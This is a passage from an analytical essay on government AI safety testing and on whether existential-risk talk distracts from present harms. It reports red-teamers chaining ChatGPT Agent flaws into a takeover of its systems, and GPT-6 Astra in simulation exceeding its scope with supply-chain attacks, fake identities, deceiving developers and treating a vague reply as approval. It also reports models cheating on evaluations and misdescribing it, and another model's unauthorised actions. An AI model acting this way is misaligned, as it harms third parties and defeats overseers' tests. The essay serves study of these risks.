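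The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were looking for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

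Within those limits, the result is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in such runs were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Twelve failures in a row would have been much less informative, because testers could then be 95% confident only that the model's success rate was below 22%, and a 22% chance of breaking into a company would still be worrying.

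A model may also fail a test because the tester gave it too little computing power. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed to use more. It therefore treats the Zero Energy results as a minimum and expects the models' true abilities to be greater. A test can show that a model can do something, but a model that fails might still succeed with more time, better tools or a more skilful user.

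The same is true of red-teaming. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the product was much safer than it was. After more work, they combined the flaws with another attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and let them take control of the computer systems the agent was using, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

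AISI also tests how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it in a simulation to see whether it would attack software outside the scope of a security test. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's products depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

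Astra created fake identities, deceived developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so these results don't measure the model with its full defences. The model may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

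OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, which fits its lower number of serious flags. Both results could be correct, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary office work and worse in a hacking exercise. But a company that relied on OpenAI's results alone would have missed the problem that AISI found.

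On 9 September, OpenAI acknowledged in an addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". AISI says its methods can find failures that resemble earlier incidents. A takeover would presumably be a new kind of failure, and AISI says that spotting new kinds remains an urgent and open technical problem.

Models can also distort the tests by cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so some successes may overstate what a model can do honestly. Asking the models doesn't reliably expose the cheating, since they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's automated monitor may also have missed some cheating.

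METR's work on the Hugging Face attack suggested why the agents had behaved as they did, which is more useful to developers deciding what to change than a score would be. AISI has also examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its tests in July. However, this kind of investigation can only happen after an incident.

These evaluations test for hacking and ignoring restrictions, which are plausible steps towards a takeover, so they largely meet the complaint that testers measure the wrong things. They don't show that a model could keep control of a society against determined opposition. They also help little against a coup or gradual disempowerment, because the AI systems involved may do exactly what their owners ask. Detecting those dangers would require watching who controls the systems and how far institutions still depend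 on people.

The complaint that the methods are too weak is still valid in a narrower form. Government tests are good at finding reasons for concern and have made those concerns harder to deny. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that Britain's prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before saying on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. But AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and published the results two weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI says it released the model with stricter safeguards. Judging whether those are sufficient requires a safety case, because a test with the safeguards switched off can't show it.

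### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

In reply to the *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, Price asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks. The House of Lords has made the same complaint as the editorial, saying that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee responsible thought catastrophic risks less likely but couldn't rule them out.

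Some critics also doubt that the danger is real. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe because, after 60 years, neither AI that repeatedly improves itself nor strategically misaligned AI has appeared. The events of 2026 have weakened the claim about misaligned AI. Agents that attack a company without permission, or invent identities to deceive developers, are at least early examples of misaligned behaviour that involves planning, though they don't show that a catastrophe is near.

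The distraction claim is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

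The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

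The experiments are less informative about institutions, because parliaments have limited time and funding agencies have limited budgets, whereas a newspaper reader can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention are still unknown.

Some indirect evidence suggests that existential risk had not come to dominate institutions' AI testing by 2025. The benchmarks that companies reported contained more than 50,000 questions about bias and only 31 about autonomy, power-seeking and self-reasoning. AISI mostly studies advanced models, but it has also worked on child sexual abuse material, voice fraud and whether chatbots misinform voters.

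The EU gives the critics a better example. It delayed its rules on uses such as recruitment, where AI may already discriminate against people, but did not delay its powers over the most capable models. However, the delay may have had nothing to do with existential risk.

The accusation that companies benefit needs separate evidence. In one version, talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It adds that companies still worry about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

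Even if fear of existential risk were useful to companies, the risk could still be real, just as burglary is real although lock manufacturers profit from the fear of it. The accusation also fits badly with the demand for heavy assurance, because a company that wanted to use the fear of extinction to escape regulation would gain little from a rule that it must prove its products safe. The critics would have a much stronger case if the company warned of extinction but accepted only voluntary tests.

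Present harms can also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may worsen other existential risks. For example, people who lost trust in their government because of AI-generated falsehoods might ignore its warnings about a dangerous system. Bloomfield and Rushby's hope that people could outwit AGI together also depends on such trust.

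The same safeguards can prevent both mistakes and deliberate misconduct by an AI. A guard that stops a bank's AI agent from sending money to the wrong customer by mistake would also stop it from stealing the money.
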